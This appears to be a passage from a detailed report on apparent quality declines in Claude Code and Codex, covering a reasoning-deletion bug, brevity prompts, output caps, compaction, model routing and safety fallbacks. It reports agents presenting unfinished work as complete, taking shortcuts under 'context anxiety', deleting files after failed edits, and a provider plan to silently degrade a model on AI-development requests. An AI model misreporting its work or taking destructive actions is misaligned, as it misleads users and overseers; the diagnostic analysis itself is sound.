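The provider's setting and the model's disposition both contribute here. Anthropic made thinking adaptive, and the model treated a question about a version number as needing no reasoning. A fixed reasoning budget would have removed that option. Adaptive thinking would also have done no harm if the model were better at identifying which questions need reasoning.

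Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user are weak evidence for this explanation. Cherny compared invented answers that had no reasoning with correct answers that had a lot, but he did not report how many times the model skipped reasoning and was right. If Claude usually skips reasoning on short lookups, its correct answers to them will usually lack reasoning too. Replaying the same requests many times with adaptive thinking on and off would show whether the setting makes invented answers more common. In one of the sessions that the user posted after turning adaptive thinking off, the model corrected itself repeatedly before finding the answer, which does not look like a lack of reasoning. The bug that discarded reasoning was also active at the time and may also have affected some of these sessions.

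An experiment with small open models gives some support to Cherny's suspicion. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a task that required tracking a changing state. The models rarely committed violations when they reasoned on the current turn, whether or not they could still see their earlier reasoning.

### A session that loses its reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit remain available on later turns. Anthropic also caches the conversation, which makes follow-up requests cheaper and faster, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny described an extreme case in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. The next message misses the cache entirely and uses a large share of the user's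 allowance.

Anthropic's remedy was meant to delete older reasoning only once, when a session resumed after more than an hour. The version that shipped on 26 March repeated the deletion on every later turn. Each request set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

1. In the morning the model works out that fixing a date error in `parser.py` would break an import job that depends on it. It changes the calling code instead.
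2. The programmer goes to lunch for 70 minutes, comes back and asks for tests. Claude Code deletes the old reasoning, as intended. The edits and file contents are still in the conversation, but the reason for leaving `parser.py` alone survives only if the model wrote it in a visible reply.
3. A test fails. The model works out that the test machine's time zone is to blame. Without the bug, this finding would stay in the conversation from now on.
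4. Two requests later, another test fails in the same way. The bug has removed the finding about the time zone, so the model investigates again from the start. Or it edits `parser.py`, which now looks like the obvious fix.
5. The programmer types a follow-up while the model is searching the code. This starts a new turn, and the bug removes even the reasoning behind the search. The results come back without the question they were meant to answer, and the model's next tool call makes little sense.

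Users reported the same forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. In step 4 the model also appears to have changed a file without considering what depends on it, which a user could easily mistake for a careless habit. The repeated deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

Anthropic calls long-idle sessions a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in fresh ones. But an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions affected.

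The same display change hid the bug when Anthropic tested the public version, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug even harder to reproduce. Human and automated code reviews had also missed it, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

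A user can test for lost reasoning by giving the same task to a fresh session and to one that has sat idle for over an hour. Raising the effort setting would not fix the problem. Developers who can see token counts can also check the share of tokens read from the cache. Normally this share drops for one request when a session resumes and then recovers, but with this bug it would have stayed low.

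The check is still useful, because Claude Code continues to shorten idle sessions. Since 30 October its VS Code and desktop versions have summarized idle conversations of 200,000 tokens or more, and they continue from the summary if the cache has expired. On 4 November Anthropic removed a fix that had preserved earlier reasoning when users resumed conversations started in older versions.

### What the loss costs

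Anthropic published no measurement of how much the bug hurt Claude's work. Experiments on other models suggest that the damage varies enormously.

Zeng and colleagues picked points in the middle of Kimi-K3's programming sessions and had the model continue from each one 16 times with its earlier reasoning and 16 times without it. Deleting the earlier reasoning significantly changed the model's choice of next action at 25% of those points. Deleting only padding and repetition did so at 3%, no more than expected by chance. In a harsher experiment, they deleted all reasoning at every turn, including the reasoning for the next action, and the success rate fell from 89% to 73%.

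Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, came closer to the Claude Code bug. They ran eight open models through tool-use tasks of several turns each and deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns, leaving the current turn's reasoning in place. These four show the range:

| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Success with earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
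| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Individual transcripts from the experiment would mislead anyone who didn't know that reasoning had been deleted. Qwen3-8B normally finished one task in 6 tool calls but took 410 after the deletion. Baichuan made a single call on another task and stopped, which looks like giving up. R1-Distill listed the same directory 418 times after losing the reasoning from the first 40% of a session's turns.

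Model size doesn't predict whether keeping a model's reasoning helps, and even results for a single model conflict. Li and colleagues found no clear effect for Qwen3-8B, but *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that the model did about 3 to 5% better on the same benchmark when its reasoning was kept. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and *DeepTool* (2026) also report consistent gains, both for systems designed to carry reasoning forward. Training may therefore matter, but nobody has published the equivalent test for Opus 4.6.

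The harm also depends on what the lost reasoning contained. In a small controlled test, Wang, Luo and colleagues (*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, 2026) found that keeping only the latest block of reasoning worked as well as keeping all of it, while deleting that block lowered the score. Deleting reasoning made no difference once the model had written the relevant code to disk. If Claude behaves similarly, the bug did little harm where the work was already in files. It would have done the most harm when users interrupted the model, or when a plan or warning existed only in the reasoning, as with the warning about the import job.

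### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 writes at length, and Anthropic wanted to shorten its responses before the launch. It used training and interface changes, and it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and the instruction shipped with the model on 16 April.

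While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the margin of error. It also says that the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the 3% may not be due to that line alone. Weeks of testing can easily miss a loss this size. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 tasks, even when the investigator runs the same tasks before and after.

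Anthropic doesn't explain how a limit on prose could make code worse. An agent's remarks between tool calls may serve as notes. In the Qwen3 experiments of *Computation, Not Memory*, 72% of one model's replies and 83% of another's contained brief reasoning outside the designated reasoning section. A model can draw on such notes in later turns, so a tight word limit would leave it with less to work from.

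### Shorter prose and less work

Studies of brevity instructions mostly test question answering, where the model's only work is writing the answer. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) added "Please write as concisely as possible" to the system prompt of several models. Their average conciseness score rose by 12.4 points, and their average correctness score fell by 1.7. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that most models made up more facts when told to be concise. Models did the grading, and such graders tend to prefer longer answers, so *Phare* checked 50 gradings of each kind by hand and found three errors in each group. This check rules out a large grading bias but could have missed a small one.

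*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Telling large models to answer in under 50 words, or 10 for reading comprehension, raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models did better on them than large ones. Large models had the most to gain on those problems, so the result is little evidence about the other 92%. On the reading questions in the set, brevity didn't help the large models catch up at all.

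An agent can write less and still do the same work, so an investigator should count words of prose separately from reads per edit, test runs and unsupported completion claims. If an instruction to be brief lowers test runs as well as the word count, the agent is doing less work, not just writing less. Word counts can also mislead in the other direction. On two benchmarks, Kimi-K3 produced about 12 times as many tokens of visible text and tool calls with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort.

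A length limit on the final message can also lead an agent to omit that its work is incomplete. Suppose an agent fixes a fault but can't run the integration tests. With 200 words, it would probably say so. If it leaves that out to stay under 100, the same work becomes corner-cutting as defined here, because the agent presents an incomplete job as adequate. Anthropic's instruction made an exception for tasks that needed more detail, but the model had to judge when the exception applied.

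### Removing a prompt line by line

To ablate a line of a system prompt, an investigator can proceed roughly as follows:

1. Save the full prompt, the model's name, the effort level and the harness version.
2. Compare the prompt with the last version that worked, and list the lines that differ.
3. Run the same tasks with the full prompt and with one of those lines removed, and compare the results task by task.
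4. Run them again with an unrelated line of similar length removed.
5. Put the suspect line back and check that the problem returns.
6. Repeat the test for every model that receives the prompt.

Step 4 is worth the extra set of runs, as *VibeMemBench* (2026) shows. To test whether stray instructions in old transcripts were harming coding agents, the study deleted the lines containing them from 62 cases and ran each case four times. The agents solved 0.60 more runs per case. But deleting the same number of random lines gained 0.48, so most of the benefit may have come from having less text. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) also used a placebo, and found that under an enforced token limit, telling a coding agent its budget had no more effect than adding a sentence with no content.

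The last step matters because one instruction can affect two models differently. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), a study of agents that assign diagnostic codes to medical notes, removed an instruction about the order of certain codes. Opus 4.6 scored 0.318 on common codes with the instruction and 0.316 without it. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.322 to 0.091 without the instruction. Anthropic now promises to evaluate each prompt change separately for every model.

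The effort level can also change a test's result. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that removing the success criteria from a programming task made agents take 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% more at maximum effort.

Testing every line is rarely practical. *Arbiter* (2026) extracted Claude Code's system prompt from its public software package and counted 1,490 lines, against 298 for OpenAI's Codex. At 870 runs per line, testing Claude Code's prompt would take about 1.3 million runs and cost at least $2.6 million at the tracker's $2 a run. With the usual 5% false alarm rate, about 75 harmless lines would be wrongly flagged. Removing half the prompt at a time is much cheaper, but it also removes instructions the agent needs. Starting with the lines that changed makes more sense.

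If two lines do harm only in combination, removing them one at a time can't show how much each contributes. The investigator then needs four versions of the prompt: with both lines, with each line alone and with neither. Writing *s* for the success rate, the part of the effect that comes from the combination is

*s*(both) − *s*(A only) − *s*(B only) + *s*(neither)

Anthropic's remark about "other prompt changes" suggests that it needed a comparison of this kind, but it hasn't published one.

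Users who write their own workarounds tend to change many things at once. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who said that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. He wrote a script to counteract five failings before every edit, and his results improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but any part of the script could have produced the improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against crediting a single feature with the effect of an unspecified bundle of changes.

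### Why three changes looked like one

The changes affected different users at different times. A user who had set effort to high and always worked in fresh sessions would have noticed nothing until the word limits arrived on 16 April. A user on the default setting who kept sessions open for days could have seen declines on 4 and 26 March, partial recoveries on 7 and 10 April, and another decline on 16 April. In a forum with thousands of users, reports of such different experiences would look like one long, vague complaint with no clear start.

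None of the three changes was active from 11 to 15 April, so they can't explain a bad session on those days. On 16 April a new model and the word limits arrived together, so comparing sessions before and after that date would have mixed their effects. Anthropic's ablation found the same drop with the older Opus 4.6, which separated the effect of the word limits from that of the new model.

Anthropic says that none of this affected its API, so a developer could at any point have given the same task to the same model through a small harness, with effort explicitly set to high. If the model did careful work there and careless work in Claude Code, the product was probably the cause. The developer would not have known which part, since the two harnesses also differ in their tools and prompts, but could then easily have set high effort in Claude Code, started a fresh session, and finally tested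 the prompt.

This comparison could mislead in two ways. First, the Agent SDK had the same faults as Claude Code, so a program built on it could not serve as a control. Second, AWS's guide gives "high" as the API's default effort for Opus 4.6, while Claude Code was sending "medium". A developer who left both on their defaults would have found a real difference but could easily have attributed it to the wrong part of the product.

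### The late disclosure and the denial

Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its findings about seven weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's executives had first attributed the trouble to changes made for speed and in response to feedback, and said they had announced these changes in the public changelog. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of gaslighting people who had raised concerns.

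Some figures circulated with these objections are weak evidence. Kennedy said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, but the press account gives no method that would allow a comparison with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. These nearly identical figures compare different models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code declined that spring.

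A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to save money and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the API's recent availability at 98.95%, well below the 99.99% usual for cloud services. This evidence shows that Anthropic was under strain but doesn't establish that it lowered quality to save computing power.

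Anthropic said, "We never intentionally degrade our models". By its account, the bug and the harm from the word limits were accidents. But it deliberately lowered the default effort to medium for speed, although its tests had shown slightly worse results at that setting. The denial is consistent with this only if "models" means the weights and the machines that run them, not the settings that the product sends.

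Another commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to tell users whenever the system prompt changes, since its published benchmark results may be based on an older prompt. In the postmortem, Anthropic promises broader tests, gradual releases and a new account on X for explaining product decisions, but it does not promise to notify users of system prompt changes.

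## Output caps, shortened context and failing tools

A model can return half a file even when it is set to high effort, its reasoning is intact and its prompt has no word limit. The server may have cut off the reply, a summary may have replaced the user's instructions, or a tool may have failed. A cut-off reply is the easiest to check for.

### A file that stops halfway

The output-token cap can end a reply even in the middle of a word. OpenAI's cap covers reasoning, as Anthropic's does, plus visible text and some formatting tokens that users never see. With *C* for the cap, *r* for the reasoning tokens and *n* for the tokens the answer needs, the user receives

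visible tokens = min(*n*, *C* − *r*)

Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and the user asks for a file that needs 3,000. The model uses 6,500 tokens on reasoning, which leaves 1,500 for the file. If the file should contain twelve functions of equal length, the text stops after six. The API response records that the reply hit the cap, but the harness saves the text without checking this and displays "File created". The user finds half the functions missing and concludes that the model cut corners, although the harness, not the model, reported the file as finished.

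The whole file would have fitted if the model had used 3,000 tokens for reasoning, and the user would have received nothing if it had used 8,000. So if replies get shorter as reasoning effort goes up, the cap is a likely cause. This request needed a cap of at least 9,500 tokens. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its reasoning models.

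Developers have reported extreme cases in which the reply is blank. The forum post *Responses API* (2026) describes replies that used output tokens but contained only reasoning. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, another developer reports turning reasoning off and setting a cap of 100 tokens, but the model used all 100 on reasoning and returned an empty string.

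The weights do play a part, since another model might plan the same file in 2,000 tokens and fit easily under the cap. But long reasoning is hardly a sign of laziness, and raising the cap solves the problem.

### Reading the stop reason

These are the main stop reasons, from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*:

| What happened | Anthropic: `stop_reason` | OpenAI Responses API: `status` and reason |
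|---|---|---|
| The model ended its reply | `end_turn` | `completed` |
| The reply reached the cap | `max_tokens` | `incomplete`, `max_output_tokens` |
| The context window filled up | `model_context_window_exceeded` | `incomplete`, `max_output_tokens` |
| A safety filter intervened | `refusal` | `incomplete`, `content_filter` |

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface uses `finish_reason`, with the value `length` for a reply that ran out of tokens.

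Two further `stop_reason` values in Anthropic's API can look like early stopping. The API returns `stop_sequence` when the model writes a word that the developer has chosen to end the reply. If that word is "END", a reply containing database code may break off at the first END in the code. The API returns `pause_turn` when a loop of server-run tools, such as web searches, reaches its limit, which is 10 iterations by default. The harness should then send the response back so that the model can continue. If it shows the response to the user instead, the model seems to have put little effort into the research.

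To test for truncation, an investigator can count how many of the disputed replies ended at a limit. If the log doesn't record the stop reason, an output token count exactly equal to the cap is strong evidence of truncation. The investigator can then rerun those requests with a much higher cap and nothing else changed. If the missing functions appear, the cap explains their absence.

Anthropic advises developers to add a notice when a reply is incomplete, but some of its sample code doesn't. One example runs tools until the model stops requesting them, and treats a reply that stops for any other reason as final. Another assembles a long answer from up to three requests, each capped at 4,096 tokens. If the third also hits the cap, the function returns the text without a warning. A developer who copies this code could present a truncated answer of about 12,000 tokens as complete.

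The stop reason can also be missing or misleading. When Anthropic streams a reply, the field is empty at first and gets its value near the end, so a harness that logs only the opening event never records it. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reported a status of `completed` where they expected `incomplete`, though the cause is unclear.

A reply that ends naturally was not truncated, but an earlier one may have been. For example, a helper agent may have hit its output cap and passed half a report to the main agent, which then finished normally. Claude sometimes ends its turn with an empty reply of two or three tokens. Anthropic says this can happen when a harness adds text straight after a tool's result. The history then shows the user speaking after every tool call, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. The harness is only part of the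 cause, because Claude's tendency to follow the pattern comes from training.

### When a summary replaces the instructions

Long sessions eventually fill the context window. To make room for more work, many harnesses then use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes.

Suppose a programmer begins a session with "Don't change the public interface, and run the integration tests before you report back". Three hours later the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. The summary includes the user's request to move the payment module to a new library and the progress so far, 14 of 20 files, but omits both instructions. The agent changes the interface to simplify the fifteenth file, finishes the rest and reports success. The programmer scrolls up, sees the instructions and assumes the agent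 ignored them, although they were no longer in the model's input.

Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely, since each new summary may be based on the last. An instruction with a hypothetical 90% chance of surviving each compaction has a 59% chance of surviving five. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes losses of this kind. When the company let Sonnet 4.5 rely on its own notes instead of Devin's memory system, the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell.

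A model can lose instructions and tools because of documented API rules. When a developer links a request to the previous response, OpenAI's API does not carry over the instructions sent with the earlier request, so a developer who sends "always run the tests" only once loses it on the next request. When a developer triggers compaction explicitly, the summary leaves out any tools added during the conversation, according to OpenAI, so an agent that stops running tests may no longer have the tool to run them.

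To test for this cause, an investigator can copy a session from just before the mistake and continue it many times with only the summary, then many times with the missing instruction restored. If the agent obeys only when the instruction is present, compaction caused the mistake. If it disobeys in both cases, the investigator should test the instruction in a short, fresh session, because a long context can weaken the effect of an instruction that is still there. If the agent disobeys there too, that would suggest the cause is in the model's weights.

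OpenAI's API encrypts the summary it returns, so developers can't read it to see what it omits. They can ask the model to list its standing instructions, but the list may be incomplete. Developers can use the restored-instruction test without reading the summary.

### The ghosts in Codex

OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 found several small problems, including one with compaction. Public complaints had increased around the 15 September launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user wrote that about two-thirds of tasks either hung or ended with "I could not do this task". The user also complained that Codex ignored the designs it was given, and another user described repeated attempts at the same failed fix. However, one commenter said that Codex worked extremely well.

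OpenAI's usage and headline metrics showed no immediate sign of a decline, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported the results on 31 October.

The team first expanded Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of the software on and off. For a week, one group worked only on proposing and testing possible causes.

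| Suspect | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Slightly worse performance on some older machines | Removed those machines |
| Compaction | Worse results with each additional compaction in a session; a growing share of sessions used it | Avoided summaries of summaries; added a warning about long conversations |
| File edits | Some reports of the model deleting and re-creating files after a failed edit | Planned limits on risky edits and changes to future models |
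| Time limits | Some retries with ever longer limits, although overall speed had improved | Work on how models handle long processes |
| Restricted sampling | A bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |

The hardware finding came partly from a statistical model of hourly user retention that included software version, time of day, server cluster and subscription plan. Tests on each type of machine then showed the slight loss. The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model can output, so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data. In one example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean.

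The team ruled out several other possible causes. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the Responses API and its libraries, and compared the exact tokens that versions from several months had sent to the model. It found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, but these had no effect on performance. It also tested every Codex version since 0.40, two months of prompt changes and the web-search option, and found no regression. Errors in setting the working directory had not become more common. However, users were connecting more external tools, and the team recommended simpler setups.

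Tibo and the team concluded that no single large issue explained a steady decline. They attributed the reports to the smaller faults and to changes in behavior, some of them encouraged by features such as compaction.

This was a far more thorough search than outsiders could have made, but the document gives few effect sizes. It gives no figures for how much worse the old hardware was or how much each compaction reduced performance. It also reports no comparison between GPT-5-Codex and its predecessor on the same tasks. Since the complaints began around the launch, a change in the weights remains a possible cause.

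### Failed edits and slow tools

The reports of deleted files show how a tool failure can look like carelessness. Codex normally changes a file through a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. If the patch is incorrect, the harness prompts the model to try again. In some reports, the model instead deleted the file and wrote a new one. This can work, but if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion, or the second edit fails, the file is gone. Logs show this as a whole-file write, one of the symptoms people cite as evidence of laziness.

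OpenAI planned limits in the harness to prevent damage and also wanted future models to stop reacting this way. An investigator can similarly separate whole-file writes that follow a rejected patch from those that don't. Only the writes that don't follow a rejected patch suggest that the model prefers rewriting to editing.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced slow commands to a security measure in Codex version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025. The measure removed the settings that tell programs where to find certain shared libraries. Commands still ran, but on some machines they used much slower code and gave no error. A calculation in Fitch's test took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026 and credited him in the release notes.

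At that ratio, a test suite that normally takes 20 seconds would take almost four minutes. An agent with a two-minute limit might give up on the tests or retry with longer limits, as Codex did in some of the reports, though nobody has shown that this fault was the cause. The fault can't explain the September complaints, because it appeared two weeks later. OpenAI had tested version 0.43.0 along with the others, but the fault affected only certain library setups, which its test machines may not have had.

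Running the same command in an ordinary terminal and through the agent, then comparing the running time, output and environment settings, would expose this kind of fault. The comparison has to happen on the affected user's machine.

### Codex's smaller window

In July 2026, OpenAI made Codex compact its history sooner. *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that the default context window for GPT-5.6 fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Vaughan, in *The 272K Reality*, dates the change to 13 July and puts the usable space at 95% of the window, or 353,400 tokens before the change and 258,400 after. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a much larger window, 1,050,000 tokens, for the API version of the model.

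According to the trade press report, OpenAI published no rationale. But users on GitHub quoted a post in which Tibo said that the larger window had used up more of subscribers' allowances than intended and that OpenAI would work to restore it. Vaughan says the release notes for version 0.144.6 described the 272,000 figure as a correction.

The cut would make the most difference to sessions of between 258,400 and 353,400 tokens, which would previously have finished without compaction. It would affect much longer sessions less. A session that produces a million tokens would go from two compactions to three, assuming each summary takes 10,000 tokens and compaction happens only when the usable space is full. With the invented 90% survival rate, the chance that an early instruction lasts to the end would fall from 81% to 73%.

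Users complained that Codex was losing track of their instructions, but their reports don't include a controlled comparison. Such a comparison is now easier to run because Tibo has published settings for a context window of one million tokens. An investigator could give GPT-5.6 Sol the same long tasks with and without those settings and compare how often it follows the early instructions. Vaughan warns that changing the window setting has broken automatic compaction in some versions, so the investigator should check the logs to confirm that it still works. A larger window could also make results worse, since models use long contexts less reliably.

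Training affects how well a model handles compaction. Willison quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. The same summary could therefore impair a model more if it lacks that training.

### Shortcuts before the limit

Cognition saw "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led the model to take shortcuts and leave tasks unfinished well before it reached any real limit. The company also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, even though its estimates were very precise.

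Near the limit, the model also summarized its progress, wrote more notes and ran fewer commands in parallel. Cognition tried to override the early finishes with instructions at the start of the prompt, but these weren't enough, and it had to repeat them at the end.

Stopping early is sometimes sensible. An agent with 5,000 tokens left should save its progress and say what remains, because otherwise it would be cut off mid-edit. Stopping early with 100,000 tokens left is a mistake, and it becomes corner-cutting if the agent presents the unfinished task as complete.

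Cognition's workaround, a one-million-token window with use capped at 200,000 tokens, came close to isolating the effect of the apparent limit. The usable space stayed the same, but the model appeared to have more, and the shortcuts stopped. This suggests that a learned response to the apparent limit caused them. However, Cognition published no rates of shortcuts, and the larger window may have come with other changes to how Anthropic served the model.

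A fuller test would vary the real space and the reported space separately:

| | Model told it has little room | Model told it has plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Little real room | Does it save its work and disclose what remains? | Does the reply hit the limit? |
| Plenty of real room | Does it still stop early? | Does it finish? |

If the model stops early in the bottom-left cell but not the bottom-right, that would show that the reported limit alone triggers the shortcut. The investigator should run the test separately for each model. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* found that telling a coding agent its token budget had no more effect than giving it a meaningless sentence, so Sonnet 4.5's reaction may not be typical.

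### Truncated answers in benchmark scores

Evaluators can also mistake the effect of an output cap for a fault in the model. An automated grader usually marks a program that was cut off halfway as wrong, and a grader looking for laziness may count the missing half as a stub. In either case, the score depends on the evaluator's output cap as well as the model's work.

Suppose model A solves 80% of the tasks on which it finishes its answer, but 15% of its answers hit the output cap. Its score is 0.85 × 80%, or 68%. Model B solves 72% of the tasks it finishes and hits the cap on only 1%, for a score of about 71%. B ranks higher, although A might have won with a higher cap.

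Dropping the truncated answers would unfairly favor A, because hard tasks tend to need more reasoning and so hit the cap more often. Without further runs, the evaluator can say only that with a higher cap A would probably score between 68% (if every truncated answer would have failed) and 83% (if every one would have passed). Rerunning the truncated tasks with a higher cap would narrow that range.

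Compaction can affect scores too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes how the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, can summarize a model's history when the context window is nearly full, with a default threshold of 90%. Inspect can also use the provider's own compaction for some OpenAI and Anthropic models. A comparison between the two companies' models would then partly measure how well each company's system summarizes.

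A low output cap can be a fair test condition if customers will face the same cap. The score then measures how much useful work the model does within that cap. To use the score as evidence about ability or diligence, readers also need to know the cap, the effort level and the share of answers that hit the cap.

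## Requests answered by a different model

A careless answer can come from a model the user didn't choose. The effort setting, the prompt and the output cap may all be correct, but if a different model answered the request, the answer isn't evidence of what the selected model has learned.

This can happen in four ways. A router picks a model for each request, usually by how difficult the request seems. A safety fallback sends a request to a less capable model when an automated classifier suspects misuse. With delegation, the main model answers but gives some subtasks to a helper agent, which may run on a cheaper model. Substitution means answering with a different model from the one named, without telling the user, and resellers are the usual suspects. (Routing among servers that run the same model causes faults of another kind.)

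| Arrangement | Usual motive | What the company discloses | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Speed and cost | That a router exists, but not always which model answered | Good and bad answers to similar questions |
| Safety fallback | Preventing misuse | Now usually a notice and a label | A sudden change, often during security or biology work |
| Delegation | Speed, cost and space in the main context window | Documentation and detailed logs | Missed files or details behind a confident answer |
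| Substitution | Cheaper serving at the advertised model's price | Nothing | Failures on hard tasks, irregular delays |

### The router at GPT-5's launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. According to VentureBeat, a router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. Early users reported basic mistakes in maths and logic, and VentureBeat notes that they couldn't tell which version had answered.

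Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the day after the launch that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" because the "autoswitcher", or router, had been out of service for part of launch day. In the post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman added that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, so some of the bad answers may have come from a router that was working as designed. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering, but didn't say how many requests had been misrouted.

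A broken router hurts some users far more than others. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard. The strong model solves 80% of those and the fast model solves 40%, while both solve 95% of the easy ones. If the router sends 90% of hard prompts to the strong model, users get correct answers to 76% of hard prompts. If it breaks and sends everything to the fast model, that figure falls to 40%, but the success rate over all prompts drops from about 93% to 90%. Someone who asks mostly hard questions would think the model had become much worse, while most people would see little change.

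The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned to switch ChatGPT users to mini versions of its models when they reached their message cap, until the limit reset. A heavy user might see quality fall at about the same time every day and blame busy servers. Users could bypass the router by choosing GPT-5 Thinking or GPT-5 Pro in the model selector and repeating the question.

### Security checks that changed the model

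GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced automated monitors for suspicious activity and warned that they might affect legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that, as a result, requests that looked risky went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at security work.

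A week later, a subscriber described the experience in the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, and in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. After turning on Codex's detailed logs, the user found this in the record of a completed response:

`"model":"gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"`

The same record shows a completed status and no output cap, so truncation wasn't the problem. The user later reported that the rerouting had come back even after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

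OpenAI acknowledged that the system sometimes flagged legitimate security work and work unrelated to security. It expected the measure to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no false-alarm rate. Most of the checks applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious-looking task could presumably have sent a programmer's unrelated work to GPT-5.2 as well. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

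OpenAI began rerouting requests before it notified users. The notices first appeared in an alpha version of the Codex command-line program, and OpenAI promised to add them to its other clients within days. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused OpenAI of using false security alarms to take the model away from users and of secretly testing different models on them. The February log supports the complaint about undisclosed rerouting, but the user offered no evidence of secret tests.

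For some GPT-5.6 models, a flagged request now waits for another automated check. OpenAI shows the user a notice and may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. It promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control", but this promise does not cover other controls. After many flagged requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. A programmer could then see the same slowdown as in February, although the chosen model is still answering. API customers get an error with the code `cyber_policy` or temporarily lose access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

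### Hidden limits and visible fallbacks

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that would have been much harder to detect. It concerned requests to Claude Fable 5 for help in developing frontier language models, for example with the software that trains them. Instead of switching models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective and not tell the user. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the planned methods from Anthropic's system card:

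- changing the prompt
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to adjust the model.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

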